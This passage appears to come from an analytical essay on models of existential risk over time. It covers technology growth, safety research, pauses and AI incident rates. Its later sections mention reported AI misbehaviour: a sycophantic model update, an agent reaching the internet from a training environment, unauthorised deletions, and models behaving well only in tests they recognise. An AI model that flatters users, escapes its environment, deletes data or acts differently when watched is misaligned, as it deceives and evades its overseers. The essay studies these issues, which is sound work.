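h = c × A^α × x^β, where c is a constant, β > α > 0 and β > 1.

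Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, society can lower the hazard without consuming less, by putting all its growth into safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling A while holding consumption constant halves x, which multiplies the hazard by 2 × 1/4, or one half.

A planner in a poor society consumes everything, so the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, extra consumption adds less to people's wellbeing and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the way pollution rises and then falls as an economy develops.

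Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and the lifetime risk is below 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow to keep the lifetime risk below 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

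In the simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1% a year. It rises by 2% a year for about 25 years and then falls, in the long run by only 0.4% a year, so that it halves every 173 years. The total risk of catastrophe from today onward is about 35%, and roughly nine tenths of the cumulative hazard, H, accrues after the hazard has started to fall. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

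The choice of time horizon can reverse the advice on whether to freeze technology. With the same numbers, freezing it today would carry a risk of about 10% over the next century, compared with about 14% if growth continued. The frozen world would remain safer for nearly three centuries, although its lifetime risk is 100%. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly argued that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high.

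Technology also has to grow fast. If it grew as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially, survival in this simulation would require k to be above 5.

The result can fail if technology speeds up and safety does not. In the earlier example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² on a fixed timetable, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all time is 2%. If k is 1.5, the risk is 17% over a century and 46% over 1,000 years, and catastrophe is eventually certain. AI would resemble the second case if its capabilities accelerated while regulation and safety research kept their present pace.

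*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a gloomier assumption, in which the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Under steady growth, the hazard then increases by the same amount every year, and H grows roughly with the square of time. Nobody has data on existential catastrophes that could show which formula is right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the illustration clear, and their formula sets no minimum hazard, so enough spending can always push the hazard closer to zero. They also assume optimal policy, though they cite work that finds actual policy is far from optimal.

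### Risk from each new experiment

So far the danger has come from having a technology. If it comes from developing new technologies, the argument for speed is weaker. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. For a given safety policy, the risk of passing through a range of technology levels is then proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1).

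Doubling the speed halves H over that range if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and doubles it if ζ is 2. When ζ is 1, each experiment carries its own risk, however many take place at once, so bringing experiments forward doesn't change the total risk, but cancelling some lowers it. If all the danger comes from experiments, stopping them altogether is the safest choice.

A good safety policy makes acceleration less dangerous. With a γ of 1.5 and a β of 2, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for any ζ below 5, provided that society is already giving up some consumption for safety. But this result relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and doesn't apply to protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. AI safety work includes both kinds. A better training method could make all later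 models safer, whereas auditors have to examine each model separately.

In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the risk from experiments, so there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go. 2PM, a business publication, nevertheless takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually raises the risk of disaster. This reading goes too far, because the safest growth rate can be positive and still be slower than the present one. The result is also about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer.

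### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many centuries. He uses the distinction to criticise Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If the risk is the same in every century, giving humanity even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years requires the extremely low risk per century mentioned earlier.

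Writers who expect a long future usually avoid this problem by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad objects that they mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present their model as such a defence. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version is robust to that criticism.

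Other replies appeal to history. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk per century must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, it has changed at least once and could change back, though technology could also raise the risk once and keep it high. One person asked whether somebody who woke from a frozen sleep in the 41st century would expect that century to be as dangerous as this one. Waking up would itself be evidence that humanity had survived, which makes a low risk more likely, so what the sleeper would expect is weak evidence of what someone should expect today.

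I think Thorstad is right to demand a mechanism that would make the hazard fall fast enough, and that Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one that works under assumptions nobody has confirmed for AI. Thorstad also points out that reducing one danger achieves less when others remain. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing a quarter of that risk would raise the average to about 5.7 centuries.

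### Safety research as the mechanism

Gan models a shorter period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and research builds a stock of safety knowledge, S. The hazard per month is

(h(F) + k(F) × speed) × exp(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of having a model of capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. Each extra 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both hazards.

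*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes its main numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In those judgements, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk would be about 40%, an H of 0.511. Gan represents the second case as a year's pause in capability research at the start, during which safety research continues. Waiting adds about 0.018 to H, so the year of safety research has to reduce the remaining 1.386 to 0.493, which means multiplying all later hazard by about 0.36.

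This factor follows from two judgements about risk and Gan's decision to treat a system of regulation as a pause, not from a measurement. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Others put the danger much lower, and surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5–10%. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting figure.

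Even with research this productive, capability adds danger faster than safety knowledge removes it. The hazard rises about 250-fold during full-speed development, from 0.005 to 1.2 a month, and at that final rate a catastrophe would be more likely than not within three weeks. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

### If the same rate of learning continued

A hazard that is multiplied by 0.36 each year halves about every eight months. If this decline continued forever and the underlying danger stayed the same, H would equal 11.6 times the starting monthly hazard. The table uses a starting hazard of 1% a month and different rates of growth in the danger before allowing for safety knowledge.

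| Danger before safety knowledge | Hazard after safety knowledge | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Halves every 8 months | 11% |
| Doubles every two years | Halves every 12 months | 16% |
| Doubles every year | Halves every 24 months | 30% |
| Doubles every six months | Doubles every 24 months | 100% |

The total hazard can be finite and still be far too large. At the end of full-speed development in Gan's scenario, the state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month. If capability then stopped rising and safety research continued at the same rate forever, H would grow by another 7, and the chance of survival would be about one in 1,000. Gan avoids this result by assuming that the danger ends when development ends.

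Learning earlier greatly reduces the risk. In one of Gan's policies, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then repeats the original course of development, but its supply of computing power has grown enough to keep most of it on safety. The risk during development falls to 2%. Even if the state hazard continued afterwards and research returned to its usual rate, the lifetime risk would be only about 5%. However, customers would receive no service for 30 months.

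The research may also become harder. If learning slows in proportion to 1/(1 + t), to half its initial rate after one year and a third after two, the hazard falls roughly as 1/(1 + t)^1.03. That is barely fast enough to keep catastrophe from becoming certain. From a start of 1% a month, the lifetime risk is 97%, compared with 11% if learning doesn't slow. If research were 4% less productive, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Adding computing power might not help much. Gan assumes that moving all of a developer's computing power into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

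Another weak point is that safety knowledge may not fully carry over to stronger models. Suppose each generation of models gets one more year of research, worth 1.03 units of S, but only half of the earlier knowledge still applies. S then levels off at about 2.1, and the hazard never falls below an eighth of its unprotected level. If three quarters carries over, the hazard can fall to about one sixtieth of that level. Losing any fixed share of knowledge per generation keeps the hazard above some minimum, unless research speeds up or the models become inherently less dangerous.

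Studies of how alignment training generalises are therefore relevant to the long-run trend. Training may stop a model from misbehaving in situations like those it was trained on but have little effect elsewhere. Better results on a familiar test would then overstate the gain in S. Developers would need to measure how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations and to the next generation of models, and then estimate how that remaining improvement affects the hazard of catastrophe.

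### What a pause does to the hazard

In mid-2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter on pacing, according to the AI Futures Project. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI development. A pause, the simplest form of pacing, stops only step hazard. State hazard continues during a pause and falls only as safety knowledge grows.

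A pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained during it removes more future hazard than the waiting adds. In Gan's scenario, an extra month at the start adds 0.002 to H but removes 0.119. Late in development, a pause helps less because the current model is already dangerous and less future hazard remains. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the total risk.

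On these figures, whether stagnation is fatal depends on whether safety research stops too. Suppose developers permanently stopped advancing AI capabilities at the start of Gan's scenario, when the state hazard is 0.235% a month. If safety research also stopped, the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% in about 25 years. If it continued at the fitted rate, the lifetime risk would be only 2.7%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation freezes the technologies that reduce risk along with those that create it, but a pause in AI capabilities need not stop safety research.

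A pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers can then move through the more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to about 70% in this way. This assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If it rises more steeply, the faster development after the pause could increase the risk. A steady slowdown, by contrast, adds time at every level of capability, and one such rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

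Long pauses are also hard to sustain between rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of growth in computing power, the follower would need less than six months. Each country therefore has less time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can last until about month 19. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 32. A permanent pause would need stronger conditions than any of these.

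### Ord's half-life and the trend in task failures

The best-known estimate of a hazard for AI agents concerns failures at ordinary tasks. In the constant-hazard model that Ord proposed in 2025, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. It succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing at any one of them ruins the task.

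Hamilton's later analysis led Ord to withdraw the model, and Zhao then showed that we can't tell from the data whether the hazard within a task falls. Ord had already warned, in a footnote to his original paper, that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard appear to fall.

METR found that, from one generation of models to the next, the length of task that leading agents could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. In Ord's model, this means the failure rate per minute of human working time was halving every seven months. If that trend continued forever and the amount of work stayed constant, the total number of failures would be finite. But if the amount of work tripled every year, as the stock of AI computing power did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, failures per year would halve only about every eight years. METR's evidence also comes from software and research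 tasks that a computer could score, with no other agents involved and few limits on resources.

The risk of catastrophe can rise even as AI systems fail at tasks less often, because some catastrophes would require an AI to carry out a long and harmful plan successfully. Suppose such a plan has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing the plan. At 99% the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. The same progress that makes the agent a better programmer would make it more dangerous if its goals were harmful. Greater reliability does, however, reduce the risk of accidents caused by simple slips.

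### Incident counts and comparisons between models

Incidents in which an AI acts against its developer's wishes are more relevant than failed tasks, because some of them are precursors of catastrophe. The public knows of several at OpenAI, including the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the agent that reached the internet from a training environment. They prove that such failures happen. They don't reveal how often, because the number of incidents also depends on how much people use the systems and how many incidents they notice and publish. An estimate of the rate is

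published incidents ÷ (exposure × share noticed and published).

Suppose a developer publishes 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while its agents' working time grows from one million hours to ten million. The published count has doubled, but the published rate has fallen from 10 per million hours to 2. If the developer published half of all incidents in the first year and only a tenth in the second, the true rate was 20 per million hours in both years. Without knowing the working time and the share of incidents published, readers can't tell from the two counts whether the hazard rose, fell or stayed constant.

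Experiments solve part of this problem because researchers know how many times they ran each test. The 30% rate of unauthorised deletions after context compaction comes from such an experiment, but it applies only to one staged situation.

Comparing older and newer models on the same test can also mislead. Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 80%, their measured rates are 18% and 4%. The newer model looks more than four times as safe, although its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. A lower score is still some evidence of progress, particularly if the models can't easily tell the test from ordinary work, but researchers have to estimate how often the models recognise it.

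Even an accurate incident rate doesn't measure how often incidents become catastrophes. If incidents per hour halve every year while the chance that each one becomes catastrophic doubles, the hazard per hour stays the same. More capable models could raise that chance by acting faster or gaining access to more important systems. No published series of AI incidents combines exposure, detection and severity over several generations of models, so the available evidence can't establish whether catastrophic hazard is rising or falling, let alone whether its total over all future time is finite.
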